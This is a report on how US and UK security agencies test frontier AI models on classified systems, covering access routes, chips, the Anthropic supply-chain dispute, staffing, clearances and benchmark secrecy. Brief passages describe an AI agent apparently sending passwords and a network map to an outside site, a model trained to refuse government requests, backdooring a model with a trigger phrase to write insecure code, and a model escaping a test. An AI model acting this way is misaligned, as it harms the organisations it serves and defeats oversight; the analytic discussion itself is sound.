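The NSA can run its secret benchmark only on computers approved for secret work, so it needs a way to get each model onto them. Staff can download an open-weight model and transfer it to these computers. The company that owns a closed model keeps the weights (the trained parameters) on its own machines, so the agency depends on the company at least until it has a copy.

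### Three ways to reach a closed model

An agency can use the model through the developer's service, a copy in a cloud that the government has approved for classified work, or a copy on isolated machines that the agency runs.

The easiest way to use a model is through the developer's service. The tester's question travels over the internet to the company's data centre, where the model generates an answer. Encryption protects the question in transit, but the company's computers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. Company staff could then look at it, and companies often keep records of conversations to catch misuse. A contract can limit who looks at the records and how long the company keeps them. But it doesn't make a commercial data centre an approved classified site, so sending classified questions there would break the rules even if nobody at the company read them.

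The questions could reveal the NSA's interests to the company and to anyone who had broken into its systems. A task built around one make of router, for example, would show that the NSA was interested in that router. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that unclassified facts about a network may reveal something classified when combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. He was commenting on a WIRED report that a contractor had connected a personal AI agent to an unclassified Pentagon network, and that the agent appeared to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture, the company involved, said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit.

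An agency can still do plenty of unclassified testing this way, using the newest model with help from the developer's engineers. But the developer can change the model or its filters between runs, or cut off access. A tester who doesn't record the exact version may unknowingly compare two different models.

Testers can put secret questions to a model if it runs on a government-approved cloud. American intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon Web Services' cloud, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a May 2026 New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The data centres are physically separate from those for unclassified work and have stricter security. The developer supplies a copy of the model, and cleared staff keep the machines running. Some of these staff may be able to see the test questions, depending on how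 the system is set up, but the developer's ordinary engineers cannot. The Pentagon has separate networks for secret and top-secret information, so testers cannot give a top-secret task to a model on the secret network.

An agency that runs a model on its own isolated machines decides who sees the test questions, and can use its most closely held material in them. It also decides when to replace its copy of the model, so the model stays the same throughout a test. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, has built a cluster of AI chips to check the models it uses in its own work, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. Getting an outside company's unreleased model onto such a cluster would be harder, because the company would have to trust the agency to protect the weights, which are among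 the company's most valuable possessions, and delete them afterwards.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the questions | Who controls the version and safeguards | What secret material testers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer's staff, within the limits of the contract | Developer, who can change either at any time | None |
| Government-approved cloud | Agency staff, and possibly cleared cloud staff | Developer supplies each version, and the contract settles who installs it and sets the filters | Up to the level of the network |
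| Agency's own isolated machines | People the agency admits | Agency keeps the copy and sets the filters, but the developer's training remains | Whatever the site is approved to hold |

Even on its own machines, an agency doesn't fully control how the model behaves. It can leave out the developer's separate filters, but refusals that the developer trained into the model come with the weights. The developer's influence over a deployed model was partly at issue in a court case over ClaudeGov, the version of Anthropic's Claude for government use. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory supply updates. They also cited occasions when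 the model had reportedly refused government requests, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. To test capability, an agency would need either a version without the trained refusals or the permission and engineers to retrain the model.

Isolation also makes elicitation harder. The agent can't look up a manual or download a tool, so testers have to guess in advance what it will need. If the agent's software fails, the developer's engineers can't log in to fix it and have to come to the site, which requires clearances. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were embedded in the NSA. The engineers may have been helping with operations rather than tests. But if an agency needs the developer's staff on site to get good results, its testing is less independent of the company than it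 looks.

A sensible agency would access the model by more than one route. It could run unclassified tasks through the developer's service while technicians installed the classified copy, then give that copy the same tasks. If the classified copy scored much lower, its results on secret tasks would be suspect. The agency should also keep the test machines separate from its working classified networks, because a model that escaped from the test could otherwise reach them.

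### Chips, power and cooling

Large models don't fit on one chip. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill two terabytes of memory. The agency would need at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes each to hold it, and more to store the model's intermediate results during a long task. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so manufacturers pack them close together, where they draw a lot of power and produce a lot of heat.

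Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, the chip that US agencies were short of in 2026, needs data centres with very large power supplies and specialised liquid cooling. Many older secure sites have neither. Agencies can't easily add them, because builders must bring heavy cables and pipes into a secure building without creating a way for information to leak out. Agencies also can't borrow a commercial data centre for a month, because companies can't quickly convert one for classified work.

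The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the shortage had hampered the CIA, the NSA and other agencies in testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, because those versions required the new chip. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* made the stronger claim that agencies had been unable to "fully install or test" the latest tools, but it retells the same New York Times story, so it isn't independent confirmation. The White House refused to discuss the shortage and complained of "unverified claims".

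The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips and the facilities to run them. It was also moving $800 million from other uses to get some computing capacity sooner. In May, Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait a long time for cloud companies to build the data centres, so the request could do little to help test models released that summer. The money was also for intelligence work in general, such as searching intercepted communications, and testing would have to compete with that work for the new chips.

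Besides suitable chips, the NSA needed a separate agreement with OpenAI to test ChatGPT, because the company's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips, so the equipment available affected which company's model the NSA could examine on classified machines. An agency in that position might learn a great deal about one model's ability to attack secret systems but have no comparable information about its main rival.

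A shortage of secure computers can also make a model look weaker than it is. On Zero Energy, the hard British cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. If an agency's classified machines could handle only one such run at a time, it could fit about 46 into a 30-day review, and only if it spent no time on installation, repairs or other tasks. The agency would probably cut the number of attempts or the computing budget for each one, and either cut would tend to lower the model's score.

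Installation speed also matters. A Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Taking four days would be acceptable in a 30-day review but useless if the developer allowed only two days. An unreleased model might take longer, since the cloud company may not have prepared its systems for it.

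In September 2026 the Washington Sun reported, from unnamed sources, that the NSA was spending billions of dollars a year on testing models. This single report needs confirmation. Computing time for individual tests could hardly explain such a figure, since the median Zero Energy run cost $168 and a billion dollars would pay for almost six million runs at that price. The figure would be more plausible if it included new data centres or the NSA's everyday use of models, but then it would be a poor measure of how much testing the agency does.

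### The supply-chain dispute

An agency with enough chips still needs permission to use the model. The NSA's access to Anthropic's models became uncertain in early 2026 because of a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had been the first company to put leading models on classified government networks, and it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

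On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. His department, which includes the NSA, then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

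Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA had kept using Anthropic's newest model anyway. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the exception, which let the NSA work around the chip shortage. In May officials were completing a classified contract to continue the arrangement. The contract left out the "any lawful use" wording and barred use of the model on Americans' data. The White House accepted limits for the NSA that the Pentagon had rejected, partly because the law already restricts how the NSA collects information about Americans.

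By August the Pentagon had replaced Claude on nearly all the classified military systems that had used it. xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed by 1 May to provide AI for the department's classified systems. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said the department had been wrong to rely so heavily on one producer. Having several suppliers protects an agency that wants help writing reports or code, but it doesn't help an evaluator in the same way, because finding out what Mythos can do requires testing Mythos itself.

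Access also depended on how much computing capacity Anthropic had. In April the White House opposed the company's plan to offer Mythos to about 70 more organisations. Officials worried about security and feared that more users would leave less capacity for the government, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A copy on the agency's own machines would avoid the capacity problem if the agency had enough chips to run it.

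### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

The Commerce Department caused the next interruption on 12 June, when it imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

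Parts of the NSA were among those that lost access. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, one unnamed person said some analysts had received notice that they would lose the model, and another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. An official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

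An order meant to keep a model from foreigners had therefore also taken it away from American government testers. It is unclear from the accounts whether Anthropic switched off a service that the NSA was using or the agency lost its legal permission to run a copy it already had. The difference matters for planning because a copy on isolated machines would protect a test from a service shutdown but not from a loss of legal permission.

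The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. By mid-August the NSA was using versions of Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test the military's defences and to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. The agency therefore had some access again, but the officials' account does not establish when access returned or whether the red teams got Mythos 5 itself. An interruption as long as June's would take up more than half of a 30-day review.

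Britain's agencies also depend on decisions by the US government. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through UK AISI. An American order barring all foreign nationals from using the model would cover the institute's British staff, so the US government could stop a British test even if the developer wanted it to continue.

### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designations in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation. It found that the law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing limits in its contract. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly.

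On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

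This reasoning could reach well beyond Anthropic, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. In a filing on 20 October, 17 former national security officials warned that companies might avoid adding safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of what could be lost because of the ban. The majority's worry also has some force, because a department that relies on a model for urgent work needs to know that the model won't refuse. An evaluator has less reason to worry, since it can record a refusal during a test as a finding.

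Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

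The surviving designation stays in force until the court or the Pentagon changes it. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, so CAISI, in the Commerce Department, can keep testing the company's models. The NSA's use of them depends on the White House's exception, which a later chief of staff could withdraw.

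## Machine-learning skill, pay and clearances

An agency that has a model running on a secure machine still needs people who can test it. Some must know how attacks or weapons work, others must build the software that lets a language model act, and someone must design the experiment and interpret the results.

The agencies clearly know about attacks and weapons. They shouldn't be short of statisticians either, since the NSA has long been one of America's largest employers of mathematicians and Dstl has many analysts, though nobody may think to ask them about an AI test. The main doubt is whether the agencies have the engineering skills.

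Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, discussed sabotage, in which an attacker breaks into an AI company and secretly corrupts a model, for example by training it to write insecure code whenever it sees a trigger phrase. They wrote that traditional cyber red teams are very good at the break-in but usually don't know how to attack a model, while machine-learning security specialists understand the model but may not be able to operate as a hostile state would. The paper gives no data for this, and corrupting a model is a different job from measuring what it can do. But each kind of team would probably make mistakes in a capability test that the other would catch.

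### Mistakes an intrusion team can make

A team of experienced hackers might connect a model to a test network through software that, by default, cuts off output after 2,000 characters. If nobody changes that setting, the model could scan the network, see only the first few machines in the results and never try the vulnerable one. After reading the transcript, the team might conclude that the model doesn't explore thoroughly, as they might of a junior colleague. An engineer who had built such software would check what text the model received and probably find the fault within minutes.

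Intrusion specialists are also used to drawing conclusions from a single attempt. When a company hires them to attack its network, one success shows that the network needs fixing. But a model that fails all five of its attempts could still have a long-run success rate as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty failures in a row would lower that limit to just under 10 per cent.

A team might also reuse an exercise that it has set recruits for years. If a recruit has posted the solution online, it may be in the model's training data, and the model will then go straight to the flaw without looking around. A specialist could easily mistake that for intuition. The team can check by writing new versions of the tasks with different names, addresses and weaknesses but about the same difficulty. If the model solves nine of ten originals but only four of ten new versions, it probably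 memorized many of the answers.

Officials can't correct for these mistakes by adding a safety margin to the score, because poor software and too few runs make a model look weaker than it is, while leaked tasks make it look stronger.

### Mistakes machine-learning engineers can make

Engineers without operational experience can run a model correctly but misread what it did. For example, their agent might guess a thousand passwords a minute until one works, and they would record a success. Most company networks would have locked the account after a few wrong guesses and alerted the security team. An intrusion specialist would have turned on account lockout before the test.

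Engineers also like a single score. Two models might both score 60 on a set of 100 tasks, one because it is good at writing malware and the other because it is good at staying hidden. Someone who follows real attackers would worry more about the second model, because malware is already for sale.

The model ability most useful to intruders may be searching stolen files. They spend a lot of time reading these files to find out who runs the network and where the passwords are. A model that can search 10,000 emails overnight would save them days, but an engineer might leave that task out of an evaluation because it looks more like office work than hacking.

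### What is known about the agencies' own AI staff

Security agencies have considerable experience with some kinds of machine learning, and any claim that they lack it in others needs evidence. Slides from 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked describe an NSA programme that used a classifier (a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples) to search the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for couriers working for terrorist groups. Patrick Ball, a statistician who discussed the slides with Ars Technica in 2016, pointed out that the agency had very few known couriers to train the classifier on, and said its accuracy figures would be worthless if it had tested the classifier on the same people. Evaluators of AI models make the same mistake when they test a model on tasks that were in its training data.

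The NSA is also using newer models. It has given staff a desktop AI tool called "Ask Mary", according to *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China* (2026) on RedState, a partisan site that was relaying another outlet's report. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) said the uses the agency is exploring include triage, which means sorting material so that analysts see the most important first. In Britain, GCHQ published a paper in 2021 on how it could use AI against trafficking, disinformation and cyber attacks. Dstl lists AI as one of its specialities, and the US Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI uses has included CISA tools that look for unusual activity on networks.

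None of this shows that the agencies can get the best performance from a new language model. An analyst can use a chatbot every day without learning how to build an agent around it. Somebody who has trained classifiers for ten years understands data, testing and error, and could probably learn the rest in months. They would still be behind a person who had spent those years at OpenAI.

Outsiders can't use staff numbers to determine how much machine-learning skill these agencies have. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold the number, names, job titles and salaries of its staff, and Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover GCHQ or the NCSC. The British act does cover Dstl, and the US Freedom of Information Act covers CISA, so a researcher could at least ask Dstl and CISA how many of their staff have built or tested large language models. Job titles wouldn't be enough, because "data scientist"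 can describe someone who fine-tunes models or someone who makes charts.

### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

The American agencies took on model testing just after losing many people. According to MeriTalk, CISA's staff fell by about 28 per cent, from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 by the latest count available in June 2026. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) put the loss higher, at more than a third of the staff by June 2025, including more than a dozen senior leaders, and The Daily Beast's *Trump Forced Into Humiliating Reversal After Mass Firing Mayhem* put it at nearly 40 per cent. The sources may be using different starting figures. CISA's budget, for example, allowed for 3,732 posts, some of which may have been vacant.

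For model testing, which staff left matters more than how many did. Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the cuts included probationary employees, among them members of CISA's red teams. These red-team members could have attacked a test network or defended one against a model. IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* that some of those who stayed had to move to immigration enforcement.

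Across the federal government, the cuts fell hardest on newcomers. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) found that people with less than two years' service fell from 16.2 to 10.3 per cent of the workforce in 2025. Their number fell by about 160,000, or 43 per cent, partly because the government hired less than half as many people as it had the year before. Recent recruits are more likely than longer-serving staff to have studied or worked with language models, so the government may have lost a larger share of that skill than of its workforce.

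The administration then changed course. The Record reported that in June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said CISA needed about 600 new people but could not start hiring in earnest until the Senate confirmed a director. The administration's budget proposal for 2027 still called for cutting nearly 900 more posts. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House had also waived the agency's hiring limits. Even if all the expected recruits join, CISA will have at least about 400 fewer staff than in January 2025, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the recruits will test models.

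Much less is known about the NSA. In May 2025 the press reported that it planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian posts. The Pentagon as a whole lost more than 78,000 civilian employees that year, about 10 per cent, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, but an agency's losses can differ greatly from its department's. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by 1.6 per cent in 2025, while CISA, which is part of it, lost at least a quarter of its staff. Government auditors found that the Pentagon had not adequately analysed the effects of the cuts, so it may not know which skills it lost.

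In September 2026 a former official said the NSA was "begging people to come back, especially leaders", according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Daily Beast in *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*. The official was describing a reorganisation that gives the agency five new divisions, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity. The NSA's elite hacking team will move into a third, for global intelligence. The agency hopes to finish by January 2027. If the engineers end up in the AI division and the best hackers in global intelligence, a test that needs both will depend on two directors agreeing to lend people, much as a civilian institute depends on the agencies.

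### Pay

Governments pay AI specialists far less than the companies do, although special allowances narrow the gap.

| Job | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Most US federal white-collar jobs | 2025 | Up to $195,200 |
| Homeland Security's special scale for cyber staff | November 2021 | Up to $255,800, or $332,100 in exceptional cases |
| US Tech Force (temporary federal technologists) | December 2025 | About $150,000 to $200,000 |
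| UK AISI technical staff | 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Head of preparedness at OpenAI | December 2025 | $555,000 plus shares |

The OpenAI post is senior, and most of the company's staff earn less. But shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary, and no government can offer them. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An agency cannot compete for those people, and should look for good engineers who want the work for reasons other than pay.

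At Britain's AISI, a technical allowance can more than double a specialist's pay. The top salary of £145,000, roughly $190,000, consisted of about £69,000 in ordinary civil-service pay and an allowance of about £76,000. A specialist on loan from an agency without such an allowance might therefore work beside a colleague who earns twice as much. The agency would have to match the allowance or risk losing the specialist to the institute, and it could lose them to a company in either case.

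### Clearances and citizenship

An engineer who accepts the lower salary may then have to wait months to start. Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90 per cent of new Top Secret clearances in early 2025, against a goal of 114 days. At that pace, an engineer whose vetting began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, would get a clearance on 25 December, almost five months after the deadline for setting up the benchmark.

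The average excludes the slowest tenth of cases. AI researchers could well be over-represented among them, because many have studied abroad, worked with foreign colleagues or married someone from another country, and investigators have to look into each of these ties.

Older official figures made the process look faster than it was. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it examined were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more, mostly because of a faulty calculation method. Officials said they had corrected the method for data from the 2025 financial year. The 206-day figure should therefore be more reliable than earlier ones, but part of the apparent increase since 2024 may be due to the correction.

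Clearances may get faster. In June 2026 an official at the agency that runs most background checks claimed that AI was taking them from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official also said the agency was "trying" to use AI for very small decisions that it would then pass to a person, which sounds as if AI would speed up some steps rather than complete a whole clearance in hours. The agency's record gives some reason for caution. The Pentagon expected to finish a new computer system for background checks in 2019, and now expects to finish it in 2027 after spending billions of dollars. In September about 250 people with provisional job offers from CISA were still waiting for clearances and other final steps (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*; MeriTalk).

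Britain has had delays too. The National Audit Office reported in January 2023 that the government's vetting service had been missing its target for Developed Vetting since 2021. The report is too old to show how long an AISI recruit would wait today.

Citizenship rules prevent many good engineers from getting a clearance. The NSA hires only American citizens, and the United States gives foreigners access to classified information only in rare cases and never at Top Secret. GCHQ requires British citizenship. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these people have since become citizens. But even a naturalised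 citizen with parents in Beijing could face a long investigation.

A civilian institute can employ foreigners more freely on unclassified work. This is a strong reason to keep as much testing as possible unclassified, because fewer people can help with a task once it is classified.

### Building a mixed team

Banerjee and Aarne proposed separate exercises instead of a search for the few people who have both kinds of skill. Intelligence-agency teams would try to break into AI companies, while private firms such as Gray Swan AI and Trail of Bits would assume that a break-in had already succeeded and try to corrupt a model on test equipment. The agency exercises have a precedent from 1997, when an NSA red team used only publicly available tools in a classified exercise against military networks and infrastructure and showed that existing defences were inadequate.

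Separate teams can carry out sabotage because the attacker finishes one job before starting the other. Capability tests are harder to divide. When a model misses an obvious route into a server, an intrusion specialist has to notice the miss, and an engineer has to find out whether the software hid the route from the model. They then have to change something and rerun the test, which could take an hour if they share a room and a week if they exchange reports.

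Some members of an evaluation team can work without a clearance. A team of twelve might need only five cleared members: two intrusion specialists, two engineers and a statistician. The other seven could build the software, test it on unclassified tasks, and hand it to the cleared members for the secret ones. Having only one cleared engineer would be cheaper, but if she left, her replacement might wait seven months for a clearance. Agencies could also start vetting a reserve list before they have vacancies, or borrow cleared engineers from federally funded research centres.

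The agencies don't have to build all their testing tools themselves. The AI Security Institute publishes many of its own for free, including Inspect, which runs evaluations and records the results. An NSA engineer could spend six months at a civilian institute, learning to use such tools on new models while helping with the institute's work.

Better software may eventually make the engineers less important. The RAND researchers who gave hacking challenges to a ready-made coding agent needed very little skill to get good results. But a ready-made agent may not suit an unreleased model or work on a network without an internet connection. When it fails, the team will still need someone who understands why.

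Written standards would help in the meantime. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked areas of work in AI security, and they placed standards for top-level red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and could profit from such standards, as the paper discloses. The suggestion is still sensible, because a short checklist would prevent most of the mistakes described above if it set a minimum number of runs, required new versions of old tasks and made testers inspect what the model had received.

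The same experts also wanted vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI work. If that led to more cleared engineers inside the companies, an agency could report problems that it now has to hide from the people who would fix them.

### The Tech Force and the way back to industry

The only recruitment measure in Executive Order 14409 gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand the Tech Force's hiring of "Information Cybersecurity" specialists, according to the text in the Federal Register. The US Tech Force brings technologists into government for about two years, and by late November 2026 it had hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector. The NSA already has many cybersecurity specialists. The order does not mention people who can elicit a model's abilities or design experiments, although the personnel office could recruit them as well.

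The programme also brings back some of the dependence on industry that agency testing was supposed to avoid. Its corporate partners at launch included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and the government presented jobs at partner companies as one possible next step for people finishing their term. An engineer who hopes to work at OpenAI in eighteen months has a reason not to upset OpenAI now. Most people in that position would probably still do an honest job, but the worry about former company employees applies just as much to future ones.

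Permanent agency staff can leave for industry too, and testing models makes them more attractive to AI companies, because a hacker who has spent two years learning how new models attack networks has knowledge those companies want. In the best-known move, General Paul Nakasone, who announced the NSA AI Security Center in 2023, left the agency in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. There is no sign that the prospect of joining OpenAI affected his decisions at the NSA, and the company may be safer for having him. But the director's office now decides which models are covered, so a future director's job prospects matter more than his did.

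People also move from industry into government. In November 2026 CyberScoop reported that Trump had picked Michael LoSapio of Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to the government, to head CISA. Palantir doesn't train frontier models, so the conflict of interest is less direct than it would be for someone from OpenAI, but CISA's director advises on which models are covered.

The government could bar anyone who tests a company's model from working for that company for a year afterwards. The ban would make a badly paid job even less attractive, and the agency might have to pay former testers for that year or lose good candidates. A cheaper rule would make testers declare any shares and tell their manager as soon as they start talking to a developer about a job, so someone else can take over that company's tests. But with only two cleared engineers, the agency may not have anyone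 else.

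## Secret results and outside checking

If outsiders could check the tests, it would matter less whether the testers hoped for a job at an AI company. But classifying a benchmark hides its questions and method, and usually the result. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but each justifies hiding only part of a test.

### What secrecy protects

Keeping test questions secret keeps them out of models' training data. Testers can do this by not publishing the questions, without classifying anything. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used both unpublished and public tests. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified,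 a public coding benchmark, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. The two benchmarks involve different tasks, so memorised answers may explain only part of the difference between the gaps, or none of it.

Classification makes more sense when the tasks reveal attack methods or intelligence. A benchmark built on unpublished flaws is also a list of ways into real systems, and anyone who stole it could use it immediately or learn what worries the NSA. Campus Technology pointed out that attackers could use detailed cyber benchmarks to evaluate and improve their own systems. The answer key to a biological test poses similar dangers.

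Developers want secrecy for commercial reasons. An unreleased model's weaknesses and launch date are valuable to competitors, and a company that expected leaks would be less likely to volunteer for a test. These reasons mostly stop applying once the model is on sale, because competitors can then test it themselves.

A columnist at Semafor defended keeping the whole framework private. He conceded that secret tests would not inspire confidence in a drug or a car, but argued that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe. He sees the framework's real purpose as giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a reasonable defence of a private warning system, but it is weaker when officials also use the results to decide who gets a model first, because a mistake then harms companies and the public.

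### Errors in benchmarks

Benchmarks often contain errors, even when experts write them. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath for Epoch AI, which kept most of them private. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50.

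OpenAI found similar trouble in SWE-bench Verified, which it had published in 2024 after paying programmers to screen out bad problems. In an audit released in February 2026, it examined 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose the problems with which models had the most difficulty, but 82 bad problems would still be about 16 per cent of the original 500.

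Both organisations corrected benchmarks they had built themselves, so these cases are better evidence that careful builders miss errors than that outsiders find them. Still, publishing a benchmark makes it easier to recheck. Anyone can read a problem in SWE-bench Verified and argue that its test is wrong. Few people outside Epoch AI could do that for FrontierMath, which may be one reason its errors lasted so long.

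The NSA's classified benchmark could have similar faults, but there is no public evidence either way. A few broken tasks could change a decision. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a threshold of 60, and 15 of the tasks reject correct solutions. A model that can solve 70 per cent of such tasks would almost always pass a sound version. On the faulty version, it would average 59.5 (0.7 × 85) and reach the threshold only about half the time. The error would partly cancel out if the NSA had set the threshold by running older models on the same tasks.

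Outsiders can also compare published results. In its July assessment, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, the public test of writing exploits. In their later assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. The testers may have changed their setup, and the difference doesn't affect either document's conclusion. But anyone who notices it can ask the agencies about it, whereas a similar discrepancy between two classified reports could go unnoticed for years.

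### Results that people cannot use or contest

The Kimi K3 assessment also shows how useful a quick public result can be. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes published their findings and reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyber attacks in their tests, so companies and governments around the world had a few days' warning before anyone could download it. If the United States had classified the result, close allies might have received it through intelligence channels, but most governments and nearly all hospitals would have heard nothing.

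Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to contest a result. Scores can depend on details of how a model is run that its developer knows best. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, when it tested the model on mathematics, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. If the NSA missed a detail like this, the developer could correct the mistake only if it knew how the agency had run the model.

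Developers would probably appeal mostly the scores that are too high, because a company that wants to avoid a review has no reason to object to a score that is too low. Scores that are too low are the more dangerous errors, so someone without a commercial interest has to look for them.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI had been the main American source of public test results. In June 2026, about a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Hindustan Times carried a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government.

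The White House did not publicly explain the instruction. Its spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort." The newspaper's unnamed sources said the halt would last while the order was being implemented. That reason is plausible, because CAISI might otherwise have published something in June that the NSA would have wanted to classify in August. But it doesn't explain why the halt covered biological tests, which the order leaves out, or why it should continue after the framework was finished. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, which could also be true.

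Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, was the first senator to object, in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for its benchmark to be made public, but he wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the security agencies and to publish its research "to the extent possible". His main argument was that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that its published findings were useful to other researchers. Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. If he is right, a developer that wants to contest a result must first ask the agency that produced it for the evidence.

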